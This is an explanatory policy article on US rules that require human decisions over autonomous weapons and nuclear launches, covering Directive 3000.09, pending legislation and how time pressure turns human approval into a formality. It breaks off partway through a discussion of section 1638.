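# Laws that require a human decision, and whether they hold under time pressure

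## What a human-decision mandate requires, and how haste can defeat it

A human-decision mandate requires a person, not a machine, to make or approve a given decision. Such mandates govern firing weapons, launching nuclear missiles, using medical software and refusing insurance claims. A machine may still gather and sort the evidence and recommend an answer.

Software might pick a building out of drone footage and intercepted calls and recommend it as a target to an officer in an operations room. The officer's screen shows the coordinates, a label and a confidence score. Nothing happens until the officer presses a key, so a strike would comply with a rule that a person must approve it. But more targets are waiting, and the officer has perhaps twenty seconds for this one, which is enough time to read the label but not to open the footage, find out how old it is or ask another unit who lives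 in the building. An officer who would have pressed the key whatever the screen showed has complied with the rule but has decided very little.

### Who can change the rule, and who can enforce it

Mandates differ a good deal in legal force. The table lists the main kinds in the United States, roughly from hardest to easiest to change. Contracts are a separate case because they bind only the parties.

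| Kind of rule | Who can change it | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress or a state legislature | Courts, prosecutors and regulators; private parties where the statute lets them sue |
| Regulation | The agency that holds the power under a statute, usually after public notice and comment | The agency, through fines or the loss of a licence; courts |
| Departmental directive | The head of the department or a deputy, and the president above them | The department itself, through its chain of command and internal reviews |
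| Doctrine | The armed services and the Joint Staff | Commanders, who may depart from it when circumstances call for that |
| Contract or usage policy | The parties, or the vendor alone in the case of a usage policy | The parties, by suing or by ending the deal |

In the European Union, a "regulation" is something stronger, a law that the EU's legislature passes and that applies directly in every member state. One example is the EU's AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

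The best-known American mandate on weapons is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The directive is a policy approved by the Deputy Secretary of Defense, not a statute, and it binds only the department's own bodies. It does not cover the CIA or law enforcement, a gap that Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic criticized in *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*. It also requires less than some officials suppose. One told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator has always been "in the loop". Horowitz (2025), whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive, points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the phrase does not appear in it. The often-quoted promise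 to keep a human in the loop for nuclear weapons comes, Horowitz also notes, from the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which is also a policy document.

A president can order a directive rewritten by issuing a memorandum. On June 5, 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and a review every year after that. Congress had no vote on this, but statutes listed in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) require the Secretary of Defense to notify the defense committees of any change within 30 days, report each year through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and give notice of waivers. None of these statutes requires a human decision. That may change, since the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defense bill for fiscal year 2027 would write the "appropriate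 levels" standard into statute, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

The department that issues a directive is mostly responsible for enforcing it, and the Pentagon's capacity to do so looks limited. Congress's auditor found that the office overseeing the military's responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten authorized posts as of February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*). The auditor also found that Pentagon AI projects do not always closely follow the department's own guidelines (NPR, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). Both findings concern the general AI guidelines, not the weapons directive in particular, but the same department enforces both.

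Contracts can set stricter limits than these rules, but only if the customer agrees to them and only while they last. The AI company Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use its model Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for "all lawful purposes". In February 2026 the president ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Secretary of Defense moved to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, as the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) recounts. NSPM-11 then directed agencies to ensure, through contract clauses or other means, that no company could prevent the use of an AI system that the armed forces depend on.

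### In, on and out of the loop

Most discussions of these rules describe the person's role in relation to a "loop", the cycle in which a system finds a target, selects it and acts. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves. For example, a drone marks a vehicle and waits for its operator's consent. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that the US Navy has used since 1980 to protect ships from missiles and aircraft, works this way when there are more incoming threats than a person can track and the operator switches it to automatic. With a human out of the loop, the weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further intervention. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the Israeli Harpy drone as an arguable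 early case, since it could find and destroy radar emitters unaided in the early 1990s.

A person's role in a strike depends on more than engineering. The defense company Anduril markets its Altius drones, which can run a whole mission by themselves, as having an operator on the loop. Yet according to Just Security, Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must still make the final decision on each target. If so, a person approves each strike because of a design choice and an operating procedure, and an organization under pressure can change a procedure quickly.

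A decision-support system, such as the program that put the building on the officer's screen, is software that recommends or ranks options and leaves the decision to a person. Because it has a human in the loop by design, it may fall outside rules for autonomous weapons. Directive 3000.09 excludes systems that are not weapon systems, and it is unclear whether targeting software counts as one. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating such software as a weapon system in its own right. House members' draft of the defense bill would instead call for guidelines on AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

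### How an approval goes wrong

Automation bias means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. It leads to commission errors, in which a person acts on the machine's wrong advice, and omission errors, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) give aviation examples of both in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*. Pilots made commission errors in a 1992 simulator study when an automated checklist told them to respond to an engine fire by shutting down the engine that was not burning. With the automated checklist, 75% shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25% with a traditional checklist. A pilot makes an omission error by letting the aircraft drift off its altitude because the autopilot has sounded no warning, even though the altimeter plainly shows the drift.

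People also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, of rejecting a machine's advice more than its accuracy warrants. For example, a doctor might see a program miss one tumour and ignore its advice from then on, even though the program is right more often than the doctor.

Rubber-stamp approval is approval without an examination that could have led to refusal, as when an officer presses the key because the next target is waiting. Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish it from automation bias, though the two can look the same from outside. They argue that bias requires contrary evidence within the person's reach, so someone who had no time to look for such evidence has not trusted the machine too much. Their example is Lavender, an Israeli program that produced lists of potential targets in Gaza, some of which analysts reportedly approved within seconds. If the analysts could not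 have checked, the resulting deaths come from wrongful use or misuse of the system, not from bias.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Training people to be sceptical may reduce automation bias, but it doesn't help a person who has only four seconds. More time is not a complete remedy either. Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish a weak bias, in which the operator never consults the contrary evidence, from a strong one, in which the operator knows of it and follows the machine anyway. Extra time can help an operator who hasn't looked at the evidence, but it probably does less for one who has looked and still deferred to the machine.

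### Four conditions for a real decision

Here, a human decision counts as real when the person has enough time, information independent of the machine, the competence to judge, and the power to refuse without penalty. Haste can undo each of these conditions in a different way.

Haste directly cuts review time, which is the time a person has, or takes, to examine one recommendation. No fixed number of seconds is enough for every case. The time is sufficient if it covers the checks that could change the answer. An operator who has practised for years on one kind of radar contact may need very little, while an officer reviewing a recommendation about a building needs at least long enough to open the footage.

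Haste also limits the information a reviewer uses. A reviewer who compares a recommendation with the same program's summary of the evidence is checking the program against itself. Raw video, a patient's chart or a call to a nearby unit would give an independent view, but these nearly always take longer to get than the summary, so a hurried reviewer drops them first. The loss is easy to miss because the screen looks as complete as before.

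Competence means knowing the subject and how the software tends to fail. People fall back on habit when they are rushed, and over months a rushed institution gives new systems to staff who have barely practised with them. NSPM-11 calls for the most advanced models to reach national security staff "without delay" and gives officials 120 days to develop and introduce a training curriculum, but it does not require the training to come before the tools. Relying on the machine can also weaken the skill a reviewer needs to notice its errors, a long-term effect that Jovchevski and colleagues regard as well recognized.

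A reject button alone does not give a reviewer the power to refuse. If approval takes one click but refusal takes a written reason and a conversation with a superior, the reviewer has a reason not to refuse, and that reason grows stronger as the pace of work increases because everyone further along is waiting. A reviewer may also expect to be blamed if a target escapes after a refusal, but expect a bad approval to be blamed partly on the software.

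The human decision may come well before the last few seconds, though. According to Horowitz, human judgment enters when a commander authorizes force, and again when an operator launches the weapon or switches it to automatic. The commander may have had hours to decide. This account seems fair for a gun that defends a ship against missiles. The four conditions then apply to the earlier decision, and the main weakness is that the information behind it can go out of date. Just Security describes a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of tanks twenty minutes after aerial reconnaissance found it. The formation has broken up by the time the swarm arrives. It is unclear whether the swarm may then hunt for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, and whether the commander's original approval would cover what happens if it does.

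### Presence, judgment and outcome

Arguments about mandates often confuse three questions: whether a human was present, whether the human judged, and whether the judgment improved the outcome. A yes to one does not imply a yes to the others. For example, a human can be present without judging. Kahn (2025) warns in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* that a human in the loop can create "a false sense of security", because putting a person in front of a machine does not by itself reduce the risk.

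A person can also exercise judgment and still get a bad outcome. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in August 2009, twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, snipers reported movement through their scopes, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos weighed these reports, with training to draw on, and authorized fire, which by any ordinary standard was human judgment. The platoon engaged the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos concedes that software that flagged contradictions between the inputs might have helped, but still wants a person to make the lethal decision.

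Human intervention sometimes makes the outcome worse. Kahn cites an instruction in the flight manual of the F/A-18, a US Navy fighter, that pilots should try to "remain out of the loop" during a catapult launch while watching it closely. The flight computer sets the angle for clearing the deck, and manual correction makes a crash more likely.

People therefore defend mandates for different reasons. Evidence can refute the claim that humans catch the machine's errors. Ramos's case rests partly on responsibility, since the officer who gave the order could say at once whose decision it had been, and a high error rate among officers would not refute that argument. But this defence also requires the person to have judged, because it is hard to hold people responsible for decisions they had no real chance to make.

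The kinds of evidence available differ in how well they answer the three questions. Legal texts establish who must be present but give little idea of what that person does. Dividing the reviewers' hours by the number of cases can rule out judgment if it leaves only a few seconds for each, but it cannot show that reviewers with more time used it. Experiments come closest to answering all three questions, because the researcher knows the right answer and can vary the time, though no lives depend on what participants decide. Approval records yield an override rate, the share of machine recommendations that the human reviewer rejects or changes. A rate near zero is equally consistent with reviewers who approve everything without scrutiny and with an excellent machine, and distinguishing the two requires an outside check on the same cases, such as appeals. Accident investigators can reconstruct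 a single decision almost second by second, but they mostly study decisions that went badly, so their reports don't show how often a person prevented harm. For systems now in use in war, press reports are often the only source. They rely on unnamed insiders and official statements, and they seldom include enough information to work out what the same people would have decided without the machine.

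## What Directive 3000.09 and the bills before Congress require

Directive 3000.09 puts the duty to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" mainly on the people who design and buy weapons. The Department of Defense did not define "appropriate", set a minimum review time or specify when a person must decide. Most of the directive's two dozen pages cover how officials classify, test and approve weapons long before they are fired, so it affects a hurried operator mostly indirectly.

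### Scope and categories

The directive applies to the design, purchase, testing and use of weapon systems with autonomous or semi-autonomous functions, whether or not the force they apply is lethal. It does not cover cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator guides by hand (such as laser-guided ones), mines, unexploded ordnance, or autonomous systems that are not weapon systems. The directive therefore does not cover an unarmed reconnaissance drone that finds a target, even if the drone works entirely by itself, but it may cover the armed drone that attacks the target.

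The directive divides the weapons it covers into three categories. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon can do the same, but it is designed to let operators end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. It may still find and track potential targets, prioritize them, time the shot and steer itself to the target, provided the operator still chooses what to attack.

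Much depends on what counts as a specific target group. The directive's examples are a particular flight of aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla of ships. Its glossary expressly excludes a general class or a particular model of tank. Just Security draws a similar conclusion from the repeated word "particular", inferring that a class such as "any armored vehicle" would probably be too broad. The directive does not specify how far a group may scatter before it stops being the one the operator chose, which was the difficulty with the drone swarm and the dispersed tanks.

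The directive provides a procedure for approving autonomous weapons, a category that would be empty if a person had to approve every shot. According to Just Security, the US Mission to the United Nations explained in 2016 that the judgment standard was deliberately vague because the right level of judgment depends on the environment in which a weapon operates. Just Security's interpretation is that the US military does not currently authorize any fully autonomous offensive weapon, though the department has not said so directly. The directive does not forbid such a weapon if it has passed review.

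The judgment standard dates from the directive's first version, which Ashton Carter, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, issued in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service. Horowitz said one aim of the 2023 rewrite was to clarify the language so that people inside and outside the Pentagon would understand it the same way, in Breaking Defense's *DoD's update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI's 'dramatic' future role* (2023). Garamone's *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023) reports that the rewrite kept the rule that anyone who authorizes, directs or operates these weapons must do so with appropriate care and within the law of war.

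The 2012 directive, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, defined an unintended engagement as force that damaged people or objects "that human operators did not intend" to target. The 2023 definition refers to what "commanders or operators" did not intend, and it no longer requires damage. Adding commanders fits Horowitz's view that much of the human judgment happens before an operator touches the weapon.

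### What designers and testers must do

The directive's most useful clause for protecting an earlier decision requires a weapon to complete an engagement within a time and an area consistent with what the commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must break off or get further input from an operator. A commander who approved an attack on tanks in one valley for the next half hour would have some protection against a weapon still searching for targets there an hour later. But the directive sets no maximum time or area, and a commander in a hurry could set both generously.

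The directive also requires an interface that trained operators can readily understand, that shows the system's status, and that gives clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Relevant personnel must be able to audit and explain the technology and its data sources. Before the weapon is fielded, testers must try it under realistic conditions against an adaptive adversary and look for unanticipated behaviour. They must test it again after later changes to the system. The armed services must certify that operators have trained to exercise appropriate judgment.

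These rules support competence more than the other three conditions for a real decision. No clause requires the operator to have information from outside the weapon system, or protects an operator who refuses to fire. Only the design standard addresses review time, and officials could interpret it as minutes for one weapon and a fraction of a second for another. The department also accepts some errors, since the directive defines minimizing failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives.

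### Less senior review where time is shortest

Directive 3000.09 normally requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and three to approve it before fielding. The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The third official is the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering before development and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment before fielding. Before fielding, the officials must verify that the interfaces, doctrine and training have been shown to allow appropriate human judgment. This is probably the directive's strongest check on whether an operator can exercise that judgment, because it requires people outside the weapon's programme to look at a demonstration.

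The directive exempts several kinds of weapon from this review. One exemption covers operator-supervised autonomous weapons that engage materiel, meaning equipment, "for local defense to intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks". A time-critical attack leaves the defender very little time to respond, and a saturation attack sends more threats than the defender can handle one by one. The weapon must be protecting an installation with people in it or a platform with people on board. A separate exemption covers supervised weapons that defend deployed drones and uncrewed vessels against materiel targets, whether or not the attack is time-critical. Semi-autonomous weapons are also exempt, as are autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel.

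The directive thus relaxes senior review for weapons whose operators have the least time to examine a target. This is sensible because a ship under missile attack cannot wait for a person to approve each shot, and an incoming missile is easier to recognize than a fighter among civilians. Exempt weapons must still meet the judgment standard and go through testing and legal review, and the department's guidance must require a record of why each one qualifies. Commanders need specific approval from senior officials to use or modify a weapon so that it operates outside the exemptions. The restriction to materiel is weaker protection than it sounds, because in ordinary military usage an aircraft is materiel even with a crew and passengers inside.

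The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need", at the request of any one of the four officials who take part in these reviews. The directive does not limit the waiver to defensive weapons or set a maximum for how long it can last. The waiver covers only the senior review, so the separate duties to test the weapon, review its legality and train its operators remain.

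### A ship's gun, a loitering munition and a targeting program

Once a warship's crew switches the Phalanx to automatic, the gun is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. The Navy would not need the senior review for this use, because the gun defends a crewed ship against materiel in a time-critical attack. The usefulness of the supervision depends on the range. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers its last two kilometres in less than seven seconds. An operator might stop the gun in that time, but has little chance of working out whether the radar contact is a missile. Someone therefore has to decide beforehand whether the surrounding sky is safe enough for automatic fire.

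A loitering munition is a drone with a warhead that circles over an area and then dives onto a target. Whether it counts as semi-autonomous or autonomous depends on what the operator chose. Just Security reports that an operator mostly flew early versions of the Switchblade 600, an American model, until the final dive. From then on, the munition could pursue the selected target even if it lost its data link. These versions count as semi-autonomous because a person picked the target. If the army sent a similar munition to attack any tank of a certain model, it would be autonomous, because a model of tank is not a specific group of targets. It would need senior approval, since no exemption covers this kind of attack.

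Losing the radio link does not by itself make a weapon autonomous. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 drone attack on Russian airfields, the drones could keep adjusting their flight after losing the signal, but operators had selected the final target groups on their screens. The Kargu-2, a Turkish drone, is a much less clear case. A 2021 UN report described its use in Libya against convoys and retreating forces without a data connection to an operator, which led some analysts to call it fully autonomous. The manufacturer disputes this. An outside observer would need to know whether a person chose those targets before the connection ended, and the wreckage is unlikely to show that.

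The directive's categories also depend on what the department intends. A weapon counts as semi-autonomous, and is exempt from senior review, if the department doesn't intend it to work autonomously in any mode. Anduril's Altius could qualify because it waits for an operator's consent, though it can reportedly complete a mission alone. The software would still have that ability, but a unit would need senior approval or a waiver before using it.

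A program that recommends buildings to strike is the hardest of the three to classify. The directive relies on the Pentagon's dictionary of military terms to define "weapon system". The directive's list of semi-autonomous functions includes cuing potential targets to operators, which is roughly what such a program does, but only as part of a weapon system. A program built into a drone's controls would therefore count, but the same program on a headquarters computer, sending coordinates to whichever aircraft was free, probably would not. If that aircraft dropped a laser-guided bomb, the directive might not cover any part of the strike. The law of war and the rules of engagement would still apply, as would the department's 2020 ethical principles for AI, which require personnel to exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care".

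Treating the program as a weapon system, as CSIS proposes, would subject it to the directive's rules on testing, interfaces and training. It would still be exempt from the senior review reserved for autonomous weapons, because an operator selects each target and the present categories therefore make it semi-autonomous. The directive does not say how carefully the operator must look before a target counts as selected. An officer who approves every recommendation within seconds therefore keeps the system exempt from senior review, even though in practice the software is choosing the targets.

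### The 2026 rewrite and the duty to report waivers

NSPM-11 set a deadline of September 3, 2026, for updating the directive. No public account of a new version had appeared by early December, so the 2023 text is the latest available, though the department may have updated it without publishing the new version.

The memorandum gives little direction on human judgment. The White House asked for an update that ensures the adoption of AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The memorandum also requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. A weapon could meet that definition even if no one approved its individual shots and the corrective action came after a bad one. The department could keep, strengthen or weaken the judgment standard and still claim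 to have followed the president's instruction.

*National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* (text in AGORA) already requires the Secretary of Defense to notify the congressional defense committees within 30 days of issuing any waiver under the directive. The notice must give the reason, describe the weapon or technology, and state how long the department expects the waiver to last. It must be unclassified, though the Secretary may attach a classified annex. The section also adds legal reviews to the department's annual reports on lethal autonomous weapons.

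The duty to notify Congress of waivers also applies to any successor directive, so the 2026 rewrite cannot end it simply by replacing the old document. But Congress learns of a waiver only after it is granted, perhaps when the weapon is already in use. A weapon that fits an exemption needs no waiver, so the department sends no notice about it. If a new directive widened the exemptions, Congress might receive fewer notices while the department fielded more autonomous weapons.

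### What the Senate committee's text would add

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the fiscal year 2027 defense act on June 10, 2026. The draft would put the judgment standard into statute and add detail to it. According to the Arms Control Association, weapons would have to let human operators supervise them and include a means of intervening or terminating. They would also need fail-safe mechanisms for manual control and have to give the people in charge enough data to monitor them. The systems would have to record their target selection data and logic, and a new repository would collect system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The draft would also bar AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon.

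The records and the repository may matter most. At present, an investigator who wants to know why a weapon chose a target may have only the operator's memory to rely on. A record of the selection logic would show what information the machine had and, if it included the time of the operator's approval, how long the operator took. Reports of near misses would add evidence from cases in which nobody died.

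The committee's language largely follows the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), a bill that Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced two days earlier. The bill would make it department policy to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI while providing "continuous and rigorous human oversight". Several of its provisions differ from the directive.

| | Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Coons-Reed bill (June 2026) |
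|---|---|---|
| Approval before fielding | Under Secretaries for Policy and for Acquisition and Sustainment, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, in consultation with the Vice Chairman |
| How long approval lasts | Until the weapon or its use changes substantially | Three years |
| Monitoring during use | No general duty to monitor continuously | Personnel must "consistently monitor" deployed AI-enabled autonomous weapons, with exceptions |
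| Supervised defense against time-critical or saturation attacks | Exempt from senior review | Exempt from senior review and from the bill's judgment and monitoring duties |
| Urgent need | Deputy Secretary may waive senior review | Under Secretary may put off an updated legal review |

The bill's exemption for fast defensive weapons, which leave operators the least time, would be wider than the directive's. It drops the condition that the weapon must be defending a staffed installation or a crewed platform. It also removes the general requirements to exercise appropriate judgment and keep a means of deactivation. The testing requirements would not apply either, because they cover only systems under the bill's oversight policy. The only statutory safeguard left would be a separate prohibition on lethal force by autonomous weapons without appropriate human judgment. The directive would still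 apply, but the department can rewrite it.

Another exception would allow weapons that no human continuously monitors. The Secretary would first have to complete a review and find the weapon safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives. The Secretary would then have to notify the defense committees and wait 30 days to see whether any of them objected. The exception is reasonable, since human intervention sometimes makes an outcome worse. But the provision for committee objections may be vulnerable in court, because the Supreme Court struck down a congressional veto of executive decisions in *INS v. Chadha* in 1983.

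The bill also tries to define the "appropriate levels" that the directive left open, without much success. It sets two levels based on danger, one for weapons that pose little or no risk to human life if they fail and another for those that pose moderate to high risk. The definitions do not specify what a person must do at either level or how long that person should have to do it, and the review clauses that follow treat both levels alike.

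The bill covers targeting software better than the directive does, though perhaps not by much. It would require review of "artificial intelligence capabilities" as well as weapons, which appears to include programs that recommend targets. But the bill also copies the directive's exclusion for autonomous systems that are not weapon systems. The two provisions conflict for such programs, and the department would have an obvious interest in applying the exclusion. The committee could have resolved the conflict when it adapted the bill, since its text differs from the original in some places.

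None of this appears to be law yet. Senate Democrats blocked their chamber's version in mid-July over the war in Iran, and the House passed its own 216 to 212 on July 22 (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). The House also arranged to attach a disputed measure on voter identification before sending the bill to the Senate. By September, the watchdog group POGO was describing the act as "almost done". But *Defense, 2027*, a November summary from the Senate Appropriations Committee, still cites it by its bill number, S. 4784, and there was no public sign by early December that it had been enacted. Both chambers have to agree on one text, and provisions from a committee draft can be dropped before then.

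### A statutory floor or room to adapt

The first argument for a statute is that the Pentagon controls the directive, so a future secretary could remove the judgment standard without a vote in Congress. Relations between the department and Congress are not good enough for lawmakers to rely on assurances. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes a year of public disagreements and frustration over lawmakers' concerns. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* argues that Congress should use the 2027 act to ensure the department upholds safety, ethics and its legal obligations when it develops military AI.

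Those who prefer flexibility can point to the variety of weapons. According to Just Security, the appropriate level of judgment depends on a weapon's function, the time available, the surroundings and how the weapon could fail. A statute that required approval for each shot would make a ship's automatic gun nearly useless against a salvo of missiles. Definitions can also go out of date. For example, Just Security notes that systems that plan and carry out several steps by themselves, which the company Scale AI calls "agentic warfare", do not fit clearly into any of the directive's categories. The department can revise a directive every year, but Congress may take much longer to correct a badly drafted clause.

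The flexibility argument is persuasive against a single rule for every shot. It is much weaker against requiring records of target selection, reports of near misses or notice to Congress, because none of these delays an operator who has seconds to act. Putting the words "appropriate levels of human judgment" into a statute without further detail would achieve less than either side tends to assume. It would stop a secretary from deleting the phrase, but the department would still decide what it meant for each weapon. Enforcement would also remain difficult. The committee's draft assigns the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that weapons work as expected, but the administration proposed to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

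### Limits from contractors and from other countries

Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use Claude for fully autonomous weapons was stricter than the directive, which allows such weapons once they have passed review. The dispute between the company and the government then went to court. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that one designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk was unconstitutional retaliation for its speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

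NSPM-11 makes it harder for other companies to insist on such limits. It tells agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have repeatedly acted against its policies, including its policy against vendors being able to cut off military AI. Agencies can grant exceptions for up to a year. A company that wants a human decision before each strike can still ask for it in negotiations, but it now risks losing the contract if it keeps asking.

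International rules would apply more widely than a contract or a Pentagon policy, if governments agreed on them. Much of the international debate uses a different standard, meaningful human control, which requires a person to understand the use of force, be able to influence it and answer for it. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons since 2013, and Just Security attributes the slow progress partly to disagreement over definitions. On November 21, 2026, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing rules, according to *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, 2026). Experts have two years to draft a text. Governments did not settle whether the result will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has resisted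 binding rules.

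## Nuclear launch authority and the minutes available

Only the president can order the United States to use nuclear weapons. The Congressional Research Service traces this authority to the president's constitutional role as commander in chief, so it does not depend on a Pentagon directive. The practice began in August 1945, when President Truman wanted to restrain his generals. After bombing Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the armed forces planned to use another atomic bomb on August 19, but Truman told them not to do so without explicit approval, according to *A Sobering Duty* (Kos and Gibbons, 2025).

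The president can ask for advice but needs nobody's agreement to order a nuclear launch. Neither military leaders nor Congress can overrule the order, whether it is for a first strike or for retaliation. Dumbacher's *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* cites a poll in which 61% of Americans were uncomfortable with this arrangement. Members of Congress have introduced bills to restrict first use, but few colleagues have signed on, and it is unclear whether such a law would survive in court. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *President's Power to Use Nuclear Weapons, & More from CRS*, the Congressional Research Service has treated Congress's power to limit launches as an unresolved question.

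### Who may refuse

The most senior officers have less power to stop a launch than their rank suggests. General Mark Milley, then Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Congress in 2021 that the chairman is in the "chain of communication" for a nuclear launch but not in the chain of command. The chairman would join a conference to authenticate the president's order and make sure the president understood its implications. General John Hyten similarly said that the head of Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, gives advice, while the president holds the authority to order a launch.

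Military law requires officers to follow legal orders from a competent authority and to refuse orders they know to be unlawful. A nuclear strike has to meet the law of war's tests of necessity, proportionality and distinction between soldiers and civilians. The Cipher Brief describes a hard case in which officers are ordered to strike a hostile nuclear state that has not attacked, when there is no sign that it is about to and Congress has not authorized force. Senior officers might well object. The Congressional Research Service expects legal doubts to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to outright refusal. Officers would have time for this before a first strike but probably not during an attack.

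Under a two-person rule, no member of a launch crew can launch a weapon alone. At a missile base, two officers must authenticate the order and then operate the launch controls together. Since the 1960s, coded locks called permissive action links have also prevented unauthorized use of the weapons. Crews can and should reject an order that fails authentication. But they receive only a coded message, not the radar data or legal advice behind it, so they have almost no basis for concluding that a properly coded order is unlawful.

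Several people have to take part in a launch, but only the president has to judge whether it should happen. The two-person rule therefore protects against a rogue officer or a forged order, but not against a president who acts on a false warning.

### From the first sensor to the launch crew

Infrared satellites would probably detect an attack first, from the heat of the missiles' engines. Ground radars would pick up the missiles once they rose above the horizon. Analysts would try to confirm the attack from more than one source and pass their assessment up the chain of command. The president would then join an emergency conference with the Secretary of Defense, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs and other military leaders, who would describe the apparent attack and explain the options.

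Those options come mostly from a book of prepared war plans, which a military aide reportedly carries in a case called the "football". The president can ask Strategic Command for an alternative only if time permits. After choosing, the president must prove their identity to officers at the Pentagon with codes on a card called the "biscuit". This step depends on the president having the card. Bill Clinton reportedly lost the codes for months, and doctors and aides separated Ronald Reagan from the card after the 1981 assassination attempt, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons*. Once officers have confirmed the president's identity, the order goes to the Pentagon and Strategic Command, which directs the crews to launch.

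A missile from Russian territory could reach the United States in around 30 minutes, and one from a submarine near the coast might take half that. The Congressional Research Service reports that some analysts estimate the president would have less than ten minutes to absorb the information, review the options and decide. Hillary Clinton said in a presidential debate in October 2016 that there are about four minutes between the order and the launch.

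Subtracting four minutes for the launch from a 30-minute flight leaves 26. If the president gets at most ten of those, officials must be using at least 16 to detect the missiles, assess them, set up the conference and brief the president. The table applies this rough figure to both kinds of attack, then shows what would happen if officials did the same work in six minutes, a number assumed only for comparison.

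| | Missile from Russian territory | Missile from a submarine near the coast |
|---|---|---|
| Flight time | 30 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Left after four minutes to launch a response | 26 minutes | 11 minutes |
| Left for the president if warning and briefing take 16 minutes | 10 minutes | None (5 minutes short) |
| Left for the president if warning and briefing take 6 minutes | 20 minutes | 5 minutes |

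Officials would surely hurry if they thought a submarine had fired, so the shortfall in the third row is not a forecast. But the president would have time to deliberate in such an attack only if everyone else worked much faster than the ten-minute estimate implies. Even the five minutes in the last row may be an overestimate, because an attack could damage the command system before most of the warheads arrived.

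The deadline applies only if the president chooses to launch before the incoming warheads land. US submarines at sea might survive a first strike, and bombers can leave their bases early in a crisis, so a president could wait and retaliate later. The Biden administration's 2022 policy confirmed that presidents need not rely on launching under attack. Dumbacher also describes a proposal to "decide under attack", in which the president would order retaliation at once but have the military delay it until a set hour, leaving time to cancel the order after a false alarm. But Dumbacher thinks the military is unlikely to adopt the proposal because of problems with deterrence and reassuring allies.

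Many nuclear crises would not involve this deadline. A president considering a first strike, or a response to a limited attack during a war in Europe, might have hours or days to decide.

### What section 1638 protects

Congress first legislated on AI and nuclear weapons in section 1638 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2025. Subsection (b), as reproduced in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, makes it US policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". The subsection lists three things AI could compromise: how the weapons work, how crews validate messages from their commanders, and "the principle of requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" to use nuclear weapons.

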